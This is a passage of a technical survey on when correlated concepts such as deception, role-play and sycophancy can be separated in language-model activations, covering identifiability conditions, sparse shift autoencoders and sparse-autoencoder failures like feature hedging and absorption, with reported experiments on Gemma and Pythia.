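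The proof is short for linear representations. A linear remix turns the rectangle into a parallelogram whose sides lie along the images of the original axes. That parallelogram is another upright rectangle only if the remix just reorders and rescales the axes. Wang and Jordan's theorem also covers curved remixes, but needs several more conditions. For example, the remix has to be smooth and reversible, and each new coordinate has to depend on the same old ones everywhere.

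For two on/off concepts, the rectangle reduces to its four corners, and independent support is the same as overlap in both directions. Deception and role-play meet this condition in the running example despite their correlation of 0.8. Deception and harm probably meet it too, since a model can bluff harmlessly in a game or give honest instructions for building a weapon. But the requirement grows quickly with the number of concepts, because every combination has to be possible and thirty on/off concepts have more than a billion combinations.

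The condition requires that no value of one concept rule out a value of another. Wang and Jordan's example of a violation is a set of animal photographs in which no rabbit ever appears against the sea. Sycophantic agreement about facts also violates the condition, because such agreement is always a lie under the definitions from the first section. Only three of the four combinations of lying and sycophancy can occur: honest answers, ordinary lies and sycophantic lies. A system with one unit for "lying" and one for "sycophantic" then has the same shape of support as a system with one unit for "ordinary lie" and one for "sycophantic lie". In each system, one combination of the two units never occurs, so the support gives no reason to prefer either.

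Wang and Jordan also turn the condition into a score that needs no labels. The score is the largest distance from any point of the full rectangle to the nearest combination that occurs. For two on/off concepts, it is 0 if all four corners occur and 1 if one is missing. They tested it on four image datasets in which the true features had correlations above 0.8, comparing those features with artificially mixed versions. The score identified the unmixed version in 89% to almost 100% of pairs. A standard measure of statistical dependence did so in 86% of pairs on one dataset but only 7–16% on the other three, where it usually selected the mixed version.

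These tests used exact feature values. Real activations are noisy, and Gaussian noise makes every activation possible, which hides the edges of the rectangle. Estimating the edges then depends on the most extreme examples, where noise causes the most error. For named concepts, it is easier to label a sample and look for each combination. If a combination makes up 1% of the data, a random sample of 300 examples has a 95% chance of including it.

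### Recorded sources and filtered data

Another approach is to record something about each text, such as its source, and use the way concepts vary between sources. Suppose c₁ and c₂ are independent within each of two sources. Both have variance 1 in the first source, while in the second their variances are 4 and 1. The first cloud of activations is round and permits any rotation, but the second is stretched along the direction of c₁. In general, if Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices of the activations in the two sources, then

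Σ₂Σ₁⁻¹ = A diag(r₁, r₂) A⁻¹,

where the columns of A are the concept directions and r₁ and r₂ are the ratios by which the concepts' variances change. If the ratios differ, the eigenvectors of this matrix are the concept directions. This works even for Gaussian concepts. The concepts can also be correlated in the combined data, for example because one source has high levels of both.

The identifiable variational autoencoder (iVAE), which Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues introduced in 2020, extends the idea to curved representations. Its theory assumes that the concepts are independent once the recorded variable is known, and that each concept's distribution belongs to a standard class, the exponential family, with k parameters that depend on that variable. For n concepts, the variable needs at least nk + 1 values that change these parameters in sufficiently different ways. Gaussian concepts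 whose means and variances both change have k = 2, so 100 of them need at least 201 values of the variable.

Independence within each source is the hardest assumption to meet for safety concepts. Sycophancy and deception, for example, would have to be uncorrelated within a source such as customer-service chats. But in those chats, replies that try to please the customer are probably more likely to be false. A researcher can check this only by labelling both concepts within each source, and with those labels, the regression in the previous section is a simpler method.

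Researchers can also collect texts by filtering for one concept at a time. Joshi and colleagues describe a result by Rajendran and colleagues (2024), who use these concept-conditional datasets to recover the subspace that the concepts occupy, up to an unknown linear mixing. In the running example, filtering for deception shifts the average activation by 0.5u + 0.4v, and filtering for role-play shifts it by 0.4u + 0.5v. The two shifts span the same plane as u and v, but neither shift points along u or v alone.

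The shifts also have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so a small error in either one would tilt the estimated plane a lot. If both filters select exactly the same texts, the shifts span only the line along u + v, which comparing them would reveal. Finding the individual concept directions within the plane requires more information, such as pairs of texts that differ in only one concept.

### Assumptions about how concepts act on the data

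Like researchers studying a finished language model, Leemann and colleagues start with a trained network. They look for a linear transformation of its embedding, the vector it computes for an image, that recovers the concepts. They assume that each concept changes a different part of the image, as the colours of a bird's wings and head do. The affected pixels may differ from image to image, but no two concepts may affect the same pixel in the same image. They call this the disjoint mechanisms condition, and they make no assumptions about which concepts occur together.

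The proof uses the network's gradients, which measure how much each pixel affects a reading. The network must preserve the concepts linearly, and its output must not respond to changes in the image that no concept could cause. A correct reading of wing colour then has a gradient only on the wings, while a reading that mixes wing and head colour has a gradient on both. If all the readings in a remix have gradients on separate pixels, they must be the true concepts up to order and scale, however correlated those concepts are.

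A looser version, independent mechanisms, allows two concepts to affect the same pixels if the pixel changes they cause are perpendicular. It also requires the relative sizes of the concepts' effects to differ between at least two images. Without this second condition, splitting a sky into left and right halves would be as valid as splitting it into upper and lower halves.

In simple synthetic images built to satisfy one condition and not the other, only the matching method recovered the concepts perfectly, which is consistent with the theory. Leemann and colleagues then used rendered scenes with two correlated features, which satisfied the conditions only roughly. The disjoint-mechanisms method gave the best results in 11 of 12 combinations of model and correlated pair. Its largest improvement was from 0.50 to 0.64 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation. In a classifier's embedding,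 ICA scored much higher than the new method when the features were uncorrelated (0.65 against 0.37), but lower when they were strongly correlated (0.31 against 0.39).

The assumption of disjoint mechanisms seems unlikely to hold for deception and sycophancy, because in a reply that praises a bad business plan, the same words express both. The looser condition might still apply, and a researcher could examine gradients with respect to the vectors that represent the input tokens. However, Leemann and colleagues tested only images. Their setup also has exactly as many concepts as embedding dimensions, which excludes superposition.

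Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, make a weaker assumption, that different measurements depend on different sets of concepts. Suppose one measurement depends on deception and role-play, another on role-play and harm, and a third on all three. The first two share only role-play, while deception affects just the first of them and harm just the second. Zheng and colleagues prove that such overlaps and differences remain separate in any model that fits the data and has no more dependencies than the true one. If comparing measurements isolates every concept, the model recovers each one separately, up to order and a reversible change of scale. Each measurement can depend on many concepts, as long as the sets differ enough.

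The proof compares the true table of dependencies, which lists the concepts that affect each measurement, with the table for a remix of the concepts. Remixing normally adds entries to the table, so a penalty on the number of entries rules the remix out. This works only if the concepts' effects on each measurement vary enough between examples that an added entry cannot cancel in all of them.

A linear representation, h = Ac, fails this requirement if any of the activation's numbers depends on more than one concept, because each concept's effect on each number is the same in every example. The theorem also requires the concepts to have a positive probability density everywhere. This allows correlation but excludes on/off concepts and any pair in which one concept rules out a value of the other. Zheng and colleagues experimented on synthetic data and images, and leave language models to future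 work. In the images, penalising dependencies usually separated the factors better than penalising active units did.

### Pairs of texts that differ in several concepts

Joshi and colleagues' sparse shift autoencoder is the method in this group designed most directly for language models. Its input is the difference between the activations of two texts. The texts may differ in several concepts, and nobody has to know which. For example, two descriptions of spectacles might differ in colour, material and tone but agree in shape. The difference usually involves fewer concepts than either text does.

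Let S be the set of concepts that differ in a particular pair, and V the set of concepts that differ in at least some pairs. The theory makes four assumptions:

1. Activations are linear in the concepts, h = Ac. The difference between two activations is then A_V δ, where δ lists the changes in the concepts in V and A_V contains their directions.
2. The directions in A_V are linearly independent. V can therefore contain no more concepts than the activation has numbers.
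3. The changes δ that occur in the data span all the dimensions of V.
4. The pairs are diverse enough. For every concept k in V, the sets S that leave k out must together contain all the other concepts in V. Within each possible set S, the sizes of the changes must also have a continuous distribution.

The second assumption allows the method to work despite superposition. In the first section's example, role-play alone looked the same as deception in French. If both texts in every pair are in the same language, French drops out of the differences, and the directions of deception and role-play are linearly independent. Joshi and colleagues suggest that pairs are easy to make by matching texts at random. But random pairs differ in nearly everything, so V can easily grow too large for the directions to be linearly independent.

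The first three assumptions imply the weaker of the two propositions. The true dictionary reconstructs every difference perfectly, so any optimal linear encoder R and decoder Q must too. Hence A_V δ = QRA_V δ for every change δ in the data. Because these changes span the whole space, A_V = QRA_V, which makes the square matrix RA_V invertible. If L is its inverse, then Q = A_V L, which is the linear identifiability from the first section.

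Linear identifiability is too weak for steering, because adding one learned direction can change every concept in V. Undoing this mixing would require, for each concept, pairs that differ only in that concept.

The stronger proposition follows from the fourth assumption and a sparsity limit, under which the encoder may use no more active units per pair, on average, than the true number of changed concepts. Suppose a unit in some remix responds to several concepts. Because the sizes of the changes vary continuously, their contributions to the unit almost never cancel, so the unit is active whenever any of these concepts changes.

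The remix is invertible, so each unit can be matched with a different concept that it responds to. Each unit is then active at least as often as its matching concept changes. The limit allows no more activity than that, so a unit can be active only when its matching concept changes. Every other concept sometimes changes while the matching one stays the same, and the unit must be inactive then. It therefore does not respond to the other concepts, and its direction is a true concept direction up to scale.

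If deception and role-play both change in 80% of pairs and each changes alone in 10%, the true code has 1.8 active units on average. If one unit mixes the concepts, the average rises to 1.9, and if both units mix them, it rises to 2. If the concepts always changed together, every code would have two active units and sparsity would not favour the true one. If both change in 98% of pairs, the true code averages 1.98 active units and its nearest rival 1.99, so the guarantee still holds but the advantage is tiny.

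With labels and additive effects, one kind of exception was enough to separate the concepts, but without labels each concept has to change without the other in some pairs. If deception changes in every pair and role-play changes in 80% of them, the true code uses an average of 1.8 units per pair. So does a code in which one unit represents role-play and the other represents deception plus any multiple of role-play. In this second code, the role-play unit's direction mixes role-play with deception.

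The requirement that changes vary continuously is also important. Joshi and colleagues note that changes with only finitely many possible values violate their fourth assumption, and on/off concepts change in this way. Suppose every change in the 80/10/10 example has size 1, and both concepts move in the same direction when they change together. A dictionary with the directions u + v and v then represents a joint change with one active unit, deception alone with two, and role-play alone with one. It averages 1.1 active units, compared with 1.8 for the true dictionary, so sparsity favours the blend of deception and role-play.

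Real concepts vary continuously in strength, which would restore the guarantee in theory, but the software minimises a slightly different quantity. The number of active units is hard to minimise, so Joshi and colleagues limit the sum of the units' absolute values instead and keep each dictionary direction at length 1. In the same example, ignoring another normalisation that they apply to the units, this sum averages 1.8 for the true dictionary and about 1.47 for the blended one. The blended dictionary would still have the lower sum if the sizes of the changes varied slightly. The proposition therefore does not guarantee that the trained method separates concepts that usually change together by similar amounts.

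A researcher can check whether pairs satisfy the diversity condition by labelling a sample, but only for concepts they have already thought of. In a reasonably varied collection, some pairs should differ in deception but not harm, and others in harm but not deception. Sycophantic agreement and lying can also change separately, because an ordinary lie and a sycophantic lie differ only in sycophancy, while an honest answer and an ordinary lie differ only in lying. The method can therefore handle two concepts that violate independent support, provided that their strengths vary continuously.

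### Joshi and colleagues' experiments

On synthetic data that satisfied the assumptions, the method recovered the concepts almost perfectly. Its mean correlation coefficient was 0.999 with 3 concepts, 0.999 with 4 and 0.993 with 10, compared with 0.77–0.87 for a baseline. This coefficient is the average absolute correlation between learned units and true concepts, after each unit is matched with a different concept. A score of 1 means perfect recovery up to order and scale.

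Joshi and colleagues then used the final-layer activations of two open language models, Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M. Some of the data consisted of 100–200 word pairs. In one set, the words in each pair differed in gender, language or both. In another, they were translations between English and either French or German. The table compares the method with a linear probe and with an SAE that other researchers had trained on a large body of text.

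| Data | Gemma: shifts | Gemma: SAE | Gemma: probe | Pythia: shifts | Pythia: SAE | Pythia: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, language or both | 0.890 | 0.839 | 0.856 | 0.720 | 0.709 | 0.688 |
| French or German | 0.905 | 0.576 | 0.775 | 0.709 | 0.697 | 0.577 |
| True and false answers | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.776 | 0.695 | 0.623 | 0.714 |
| Sycophancy | 0.707 | 0.634 | 1.000 | 0.430 | 0.493 | 0.983 |
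| Refusal | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.900 | 0.478 | 0.415 | 0.567 |

The most striking result is for French and German on Gemma, which Joshi and colleagues present as their test of correlated concepts. But on Pythia the advantage over the SAE is only 0.012, less than the variation between runs. The design also makes separation easy, because each pair contains only one of the two changes, even though they are related as changes of language. Deception and role-play are harder to separate because they usually change together. The gender-and-language data is closer to that case, and the advantage over the SAE on that data was 0.05 on Gemma and 0.01 on Pythia.

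The probe scored higher than the shift autoencoder on sycophancy and refusal in both models, often by a wide margin, so anyone with labels for these behaviours has little reason not to use them. The scores measure only how closely the sycophancy unit follows the sycophancy label, so they don't show whether the unit responds to agreement or deception.

The theory requires the number of units to equal the number of varying concepts. Nobody knows that number for real text, so Joshi and colleagues used as many units as the activation has dimensions. When they compared the two choices on five datasets, scores fell from 0.93–0.99 with the correct number of units to 0.69–0.76 with more, but steering directions became more similar to the true differences between activations. Joshi and colleagues could not tell whether the lower scores meant that the units had become more mixed.

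In their steering tests, a direction for translating English into French, learned from words for occupations, also worked on words for household objects. Ordinary SAEs did no better than simple baselines on those words. They also steered Gemma with a gender direction from a dataset of biographies, and female pronouns appeared at lower steering strengths than with the SAE's direction.

The printed examples suggest that steering has a side effect. Without steering, three continuations of "The CEO of the tech startup announced" concerned a shutdown, job cuts and a new vision for healthcare. At a steering strength of 1, all three had a female CEO who was resigning or retiring. This may be partly grammatical, since "announced her" leads easily to "resignation", and there are only three examples. But even a pure gender direction could have this effect if the model associates women executives with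 departures. Identifying a concept direction guarantees what changes in the activation at that layer, but the model's later computations can still cause other changes as a result.

### The assumptions compared

| Assumption | What it allows | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent concepts, at most one of them Gaussian | Linear recovery of concepts from activations alone | Any dependence between concepts |
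| Independent support | Strong correlation, if every combination of values can occur | One concept ruling out a value of another, as with sycophantic agreement and honesty; noise that hides the edges of the support |
| Independence within recorded sources (iVAE) | Correlation that arises from differences between sources | Correlation within a source; too few sources, or sources that are too similar |
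| Datasets filtered for each concept | Recovery of the subspace that correlated concepts share, but not of each direction | Filters that select the same texts |
| Separate or perpendicular effects on the input | Any correlation, in a linear embedding without superposition | Concepts that act through the same words in similar ways; a network that reacts to irrelevant changes |
| Different sets of concepts behind different measurements | Dependent concepts and nonlinear effects | Linear representations in which concepts share measurements; on/off concepts; impossible combinations |
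| Sparse differences between paired texts | Correlated concepts, if each sometimes changes without the other | Concepts that always change together; exceptions in only one direction; on/off changes; more varying concepts than the activation has numbers |

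## When a sparse dictionary separates concepts that occur together

Researchers who train a sparse autoencoder hope that the few latents active on each input match the concepts present. For this to happen, there must be only one sparse dictionary that fits the data, since otherwise training could return any of several, and that dictionary must consist of the true concepts. The first requirement can be met even when the concepts are quite correlated. The second is harder to meet, because a dictionary that blends correlated concepts often has a lower training loss than the true one.

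### When a sparse code is unique

Suppose first that the dictionary is known, and let its directions, each of length 1, be the columns of a matrix B. Sparse coding an activation h means finding a code z with at most k nonzero entries that makes Bz as close as possible to h.

If two such codes z and z′ both rebuild h exactly, then B(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. So codes are unique if every set of 2k directions is linearly independent. In the first section's example, the directions are deception (1, 0), role-play (1, 1) and French (0, 1). Any two of them are independent, so codes with one active entry are unique, but all three are dependent, so codes with two active entries are not.

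Nobody can check every set of 2k directions in a large dictionary, so theorists look for simpler conditions. One is based on coherence, μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions. David Donoho and Michael Elad proved in 2003 that a code is unique if it has fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 active entries. Any m directions of length 1 are linearly independent when (m − 1)μ is less than 1, because each overlaps too little with the others for them to cancel it. Setting m = 2k gives the bound.

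This bound is too strict for most SAEs. In any dictionary of 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, some pair has a cosine similarity of at least 0.033. The bound therefore guarantees uniqueness for at most 15 active latents, but SAEs of this size often use 40 or more.

The restricted isometry property is a less wasteful condition. It requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Bz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some δ below 1 and every z with at most 2k nonzero entries. In other words, small groups of directions are close to perpendicular. If B(z − z′) = 0, the left-hand inequality forces z and z′ to be equal. The property also helps when reconstruction is imperfect. If two codes both come within ε of h, then Bz and Bz′ are at most 2ε apart, so the codes themselves are at most 2ε/√(1 − δ) apart.

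For a pair of directions, δ is the absolute value of their cosine similarity. If deception's direction is (1, 0) and role-play's is (1, 0.1), the similarity is 0.995 and the factor 1/√(1 − δ) is 14. Even when the reconstruction error is small, estimates of how much of each concept is present can then differ a lot. This is a realistic worry for correlated concepts, since Prieto and colleagues' small networks learned similar directions for words that occur together.

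Both conditions concern only the directions. Once the dictionary is known, it makes no difference to uniqueness how often two concepts occur together.

### Learning the dictionary as well

Co-occurrence does matter when the dictionary is unknown, and the classical theorems make strong assumptions about which latents are active together. The 2006 uniqueness theorem of Michal Aharon, Elad and Alfred Bruckstein requires examples of every possible set of k active latents. With 4,096 latents and k = 40, there are more than 10⁹⁶ such sets.

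Other theorems assume that codes are random. Daniel Spielman, Huan Wang and John Wright proved in 2012 that an efficient algorithm can recover a dictionary with as many directions as dimensions if each latent switches on independently of the others. For larger dictionaries, *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) cites a result by Siqi Wu and Bin Yu (2018) that allows the number of active latents to grow like 1/μ² instead of 1/μ. That guarantee is only local, meaning no small change to the true dictionary lowers the loss, and it also assumes uncorrelated codes.

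Deception and role-play satisfy neither kind of assumption. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) replace these assumptions with a much weaker one. They call an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data produce nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign. This definition does not involve true concepts, so researchers can test it on real activations by training several times and comparing the results.

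They compare the codes separately because two training runs can learn the same dictionary and still encode the same input differently. Consider four latents with directions along (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), of which two may be active at once. The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two vectors, but it is also two-thirds of the sum of the last two, so one run could encode it with the first pair of latents and another run with the second pair.

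Nelson and colleagues prove that dictionaries of this kind exist for any number of active latents greater than one. Every encoder for such a dictionary has an alternative that reconstructs just as accurately but activates different latents on some inputs. The theorem doesn't show whether trained SAEs have such dictionaries, so that has to be measured.

### A condition on which latents fire together

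The positive result uses an approximate restricted isometry property. The inequality has to hold only for the combined active latents of any two inputs in the data.

It also needs a richness assumption about supports, where the support of a code is its set of active latents. For every latent, there must be two inputs whose supports share only that latent. For every pair of latents, there must be two inputs with no active latents in common, one that activates the first latent and one that activates the second.

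The assumption therefore requires that, for any two latents, each sometimes occurs without the other. This is the overlap condition from the first section, applied to latents. If the deception latent never fired without the role-play latent, for example, any two supports that shared deception would also share role-play, which the assumption rules out. As long as the condition holds, the latents can be correlated to any degree, and most combinations need never occur.

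The last main assumption is that the active latents' values vary enough. After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues formalised their proofs in the proof checker Lean and found that the original version of this assumption was too weak. The corrected version requires the values for each support to spread over a region with nonzero volume, which excludes latents that are only on or off.

The theorem is that, under these assumptions, two SAEs with low enough reconstruction error have nearly the same dictionaries and codes, and the differences vanish as the error goes to zero. The proof uses the fact that each support spans a flat patch of activation space. If both SAEs reconstruct accurately, each patch in the first must nearly coincide with a patch in the second, because the examples on it vary enough to determine its orientation.

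If deception and French are active on one input, and deception and harm on another, the two inputs' patches intersect in a single line, the direction of the deception latent. The matching patches in the second SAE must intersect in nearly the same line, so this SAE has nearly the same direction. If deception always occurred with role-play, the patches would instead intersect in a plane, and the argument would determine that plane but no direction within it.

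The formal theorem requires far more accuracy than current SAEs achieve. With 40 active latents and activations of length 1, its limit on the error is at most 0.7% of the activation's length, even if the directions are perpendicular. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on a language model had typical errors of about 40%. The theorem therefore does not cover these SAEs, though it suggests which properties make runs agree.

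### Agreement between runs on Pythia-160M

Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs on the 768-dimensional activations of Pythia-160M, a small open model, using 512 million tokens. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, 40 of them active on each token. They started from a standard design and made three changes in turn. First, they allowed latents to take negative values. Then they added a penalty on overlap between the directions of latents that are active together, to encourage approximate restricted isometry. Finally, they replaced the usual one-step encoder with one that refines the code over several steps.

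In the table, dictionary similarity is the average absolute cosine similarity between matched latents from two runs. The next column gives the number of latents active in both runs on a token, divided by the number active in either. In the last column, a standard sparse-coding algorithm, rather than the SAE's own encoder, chooses the active latents.

| SAE | Squared error | Dictionary similarity | Shared active latents | Shared active latents, separate algorithm |
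|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| Negative values allowed | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| With overlap penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| With multi-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |

A score of 0.398 means two standard runs agree on roughly 23 of the 40 active latents. Allowing negative values raises this to about 31. The overlap penalty, the change the theorem motivates, helped the separate algorithm but reduced agreement between the SAEs' own codes. The multi-step encoder had the best reconstruction and the worst agreement, so lower error did not increase agreement between runs.

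The measure behind the penalty can also miss the pairs that matter most here, because it averages over all directions in a set of 80, while the theorem depends on the worst case. A single pair with a cosine similarity of 0.9 adds only 0.02 to the measure, which was 0.183 for the standard SAE and 0.114 with the penalty.

The penalty could make a dictionary learn the wrong directions. If the true directions are (1, 0) for deception and (1, 1) for role-play, their cosine similarity is 0.71, and the penalty is high whenever both are active. The perpendicular pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) spans the same plane with no penalty, but its second direction is role-play minus deception.

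On the first of two synthetic datasets, two standard runs agreed even less, with a score of 0.113 for shared active latents, but all three changes together raised the score to 0.997. However, Nelson and colleagues made each synthetic code by drawing 4,096 independent random values and keeping the 40 largest in absolute value, so no pair of concepts tended to occur together more often than any other pair. For the second dataset, they made the directions more similar to each other but drew the codes in the same way, so neither dataset tests what happens when the codes are correlated.

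### When two concepts share one latent

What runs agree on depends on the training loss, and is a separate question from whether they agree. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) starts with the smallest possible SAE, which has a single latent.

Let the perpendicular unit vectors f₁ and f₂ be the directions for lying and sycophancy. Under the first section's definitions, sycophantic agreement about facts is always a lie. Suppose 30% of examples are ordinary lies with activation f₁, 10% are sycophantic lies with activation f₁ + f₂, and the remaining 60% have activation zero. The SAE has no bias term and uses the same unit vector l to read an activation x and to rebuild it as (l·x)l.

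The squared error for an example is ‖x‖² − (l·x)². The best direction is therefore the one that maximises the average of (l·x)², which equals lᵀMl, where

M = [[0.4, 0.1], [0.1, 0.1]].

M's diagonal entries are the shares of examples with lying and with sycophancy, and its off-diagonal entry is the share with both. The maximum lies along M's top eigenvector, which is f₁ + 0.30f₂ before rescaling.

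A latent pointing exactly along f₁ would rebuild ordinary lies perfectly but lose all the sycophancy, for an average error of 0.100. The mixed latent has an error of 0.08 on each ordinary lie but cuts the error on each sycophantic lie from 1 to 0.45, for an average of 0.070. Anyone inspecting it would label it "lying", since it fires on all lies and nothing else. But it responds 30% more strongly to sycophantic lies than to ordinary ones, and steering with it would add sycophancy. Limiting how often latents fire does not prevent this mixing, called feature hedging, because the mixed latent fires on exactly the same examples as the pure one.

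The formula also predicts what trained SAEs learn. In one of Chanin and colleagues' experiments, f₁ was present in 25% of examples and f₂ in 20% of those. The top eigenvector is then f₁ + 0.24f₂, and the trained latent contained about a quarter as much of f₂ as of f₁.

Hedging also occurs without such a strict hierarchy. When f₂ was more common with f₁ than without it (20% against 10%), the latent still included some of f₂ under a weak sparsity penalty. A stronger penalty removed the mixing, because here a mixed latent also fires when f₂ occurs alone. When f₂ was less common with f₁, the latent included a negative amount of f₂, and a stronger penalty made no difference. When the two were independent, the latent represented only f₁, and the SAE's bias term accounted for the average amount of f₂.

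With two latents instead of one, the SAE recovered both concepts perfectly, whether their correlation was positive or negative, so correlation alone did not cause the problem. But Chanin and colleagues argue that SAEs for language models always have too few latents, since even the largest ones seem to miss concepts.

### Merged latents

An SAE with plenty of latents can still blend concepts because, as with the sparse shift autoencoder, merging them lowers the penalty on total activity. If two concepts with perpendicular directions f₁ and f₂ occur together, each at strength 1, two separate latents have a total activity of 2. One merged latent along f₁ + f₂ reconstructs the activation just as well with an activity of √2, or about 1.41.

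The effect is large in the running example, where deception and role-play occur together in 45% of examples and separately in 5% each. The true dictionary has an average activity of 1.0, while a dictionary with three latents, for deception alone, role-play alone and the two together, averages 0.74. The three-latent dictionary also averages 0.55 active latents per example instead of 1.0, so it would also have a lower penalty if the penalty were on the number of active latents.

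In this dictionary, the latent that points exactly along deception's direction fires only when there is no role-play. It misses 90% of deception, yet a researcher who found it could easily mistake it for a clean deception detector. The merged latent fires on that 90%, but the researcher would have to know to combine the two.

### Feature absorption

When one concept implies another, the sparsity penalty can stop the general concept's latent from firing on some inputs where the concept is present, even if no latents are added to the dictionary. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the word "short", which starts with S. In the ideal dictionary, the latents for "short" and "starts with S" both fire on this word. But if the "short" latent's direction also includes "starts with S", the reconstruction is still perfect when the "starts with S" latent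 doesn't fire.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial concepts and four latents. When the concepts were independent, the SAE recovered all of them. They then changed the data so that a specific concept, present in 5% of examples, occurred only alongside a general one, present in 25%. The general concept's latent stopped firing whenever the specific concept was present. By the calculation used for merged latents, this lowers the average combined activity of the two latents from 0.30 to 0.27.

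They found the same pattern in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. One latent for Gemma 2 2B detects words starting with S reasonably well but doesn't fire on "short", where a latent for that specific word fires instead. The "short" latent's direction is only about a fifth as similar to a "starts with S" probe as the first latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe's direction.

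An intervention confirmed that the model uses this component. Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly reduced the model's tendency to name S as the first letter. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones for Llama and Qwen models. Their measure probably understates it, because it counts only cases where the general latent does not fire at all and a single other latent has by far the largest effect. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, extends the measure to cases where the general latent fires too weakly and to cases where several latents together supply the missing part.

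Spelling has the advantage that its labels are certain, but the mechanism isn't specific to spelling and could also affect lying and sycophantic agreement. A latent for lying could fire on ordinary lies but not on sycophantic ones, where the sycophancy latent fires instead. A researcher who read only the examples on which the lying latent fires would never notice the sycophantic lies it misses, because those examples would all look correct.

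### The trade-off between hedging and absorption

| | Feature hedging | Feature absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause in the training loss | Reconstruction error | Sparsity |
| Relation between the concepts | Any correlation | One implies the other |
| Latents available | One concept has no latent of its own | Both concepts have latents |
| Effect on the general latent | Its direction includes part of the other concept | It fails to fire when the specific concept is present |
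| Gets worse with | Fewer latents | More latents, or fewer active at once |

Adding latents reduces hedging but increases absorption. Among the Gemma Scope SAEs, absorption was more common in those with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, and more common in those with fewer active latents per token.

Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced Matryoshka SAEs in 2025 to prevent absorption. The first few latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, as must the first few hundred, and so on. A general latent near the start therefore still has to activate on "short", because the early groups must reconstruct the activation without the "short" latent. But each early group acts as a very narrow SAE, so it hedges more.

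Hedging makes the general latent respond more when the specific concept is present, while absorption makes it respond less. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues therefore adjust the weight of the early groups in the loss to make the two errors cancel. With one general concept and three equally common specific ones, the right weight cancelled the errors almost exactly. When the specific concepts had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them, and the best compromise left some hedging of the most common one and some absorption of the rarest.

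On Gemma 2 2B, an SAE with an intermediate weight did better than both a standard SAE and an ordinary matryoshka SAE on several tests, including one of how well single latents predict labelled concepts. Larger weights did better on one test of removing unwanted concepts, and Chanin and colleagues could not fully explain the discrepancy.

### The wrong number of active latents

An SAE with enough latents for every concept can still blend concepts if too few latents may be active at once. Suppose the SAE in the running example has two latents but can use only one per input. The true dictionary can then represent only one of the two concepts when they occur together, which gives an average squared error of 0.45. A dictionary with one latent along u + v and the other along u has error only when role-play occurs alone, and its average squared error is 0.025.

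Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a version of this result for two perpendicular concepts. They also show that the true dictionary is not a local minimum, so training moves away from it even when initialized there.

They demonstrated this with five artificial concepts, of which two were active on average. The first was correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an average of 2 active latents recovered all five. They then started another SAE at the correct solution but limited it to an average of 1.8 active latents. Training mixed the first concept into the latents for the other four, with the same sign as the correlation. When the concepts were uncorrelated, the same limit caused no mixing.

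In an experiment with 50 concepts, an average of 11 of them active at once, an SAE limited to 5 active latents had a squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for the true dictionary under the same limit. Researchers commonly compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against the number of active latents, and the true dictionary would look worse on such a plot.

Allowing too many active latents also caused mixing, but many latents stayed correct, whereas allowing too few affected all of them. The SAE learned the correct latents when the limit started too high and was lowered during training, but it got stuck with many mixed latents when the limit started too low and was raised.

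Nobody knows the right number of active latents for a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing the number at which the latents' directions overlap least on average, because latents that blend concepts share components. In the artificial data, this number matched the true one. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, overlap rose sharply below about 200 active latents. Single latents and small groups of latents also predicted labelled concepts best at around 200. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents.

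The evidence for aiming for 200 active latents is weaker than the evidence that very low numbers do harm. On Gemma, the overlap was nearly flat over a wide range, and the researchers recommend the measure mainly for ruling out numbers that are clearly too low. The measure also relies on true concept directions being close to perpendicular, which may be false for correlated concepts. The best number seems to vary between concepts. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues got the cleanest first-letter latents for the same model with 25 to 100 active latents, although results differed from letter to letter.

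### Measuring hedging in Gemma 2 2B

Hedging is difficult to observe in a real model because the true directions are unknown. *Feature Hedging* tests for it indirectly, by adding latents to a trained SAE. If an existing latent contains part of a concept that has no latent, giving that concept its own latent should remove that part from the existing one. Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents and trained for another 250 million. For comparison, they also continued training the original SAEs on the same additional tokens without adding latents. They then compared the original latents in the two versions. Their hedging score measures how far the difference lies along the new latents' directions, beyond what random directions would give.

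The score fell as SAEs became wider. It was much higher in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than in wider ones, but it stayed above zero at 65,536 latents, the largest size tested. The number of active latents affected the score much less than width did, although SAEs with a fixed average number of active latents scored higher when that number was very low.

In one case, a single added latent came to fire on references to style sheets in the code of web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction fired on "rel", an attribute that web pages use mostly to link style sheets. Hedging should be strongest in related pairs like this, but this is one example, inspected by hand. The score can't separate hedging from other reasons for a latent to move, such as a new latent taking over some of its inputs. It supports the claim that correlated concepts leak into each other's latents in real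 SAEs, but it doesn't show how much of any particular latent is leakage.

### Why agreement between runs is not enough

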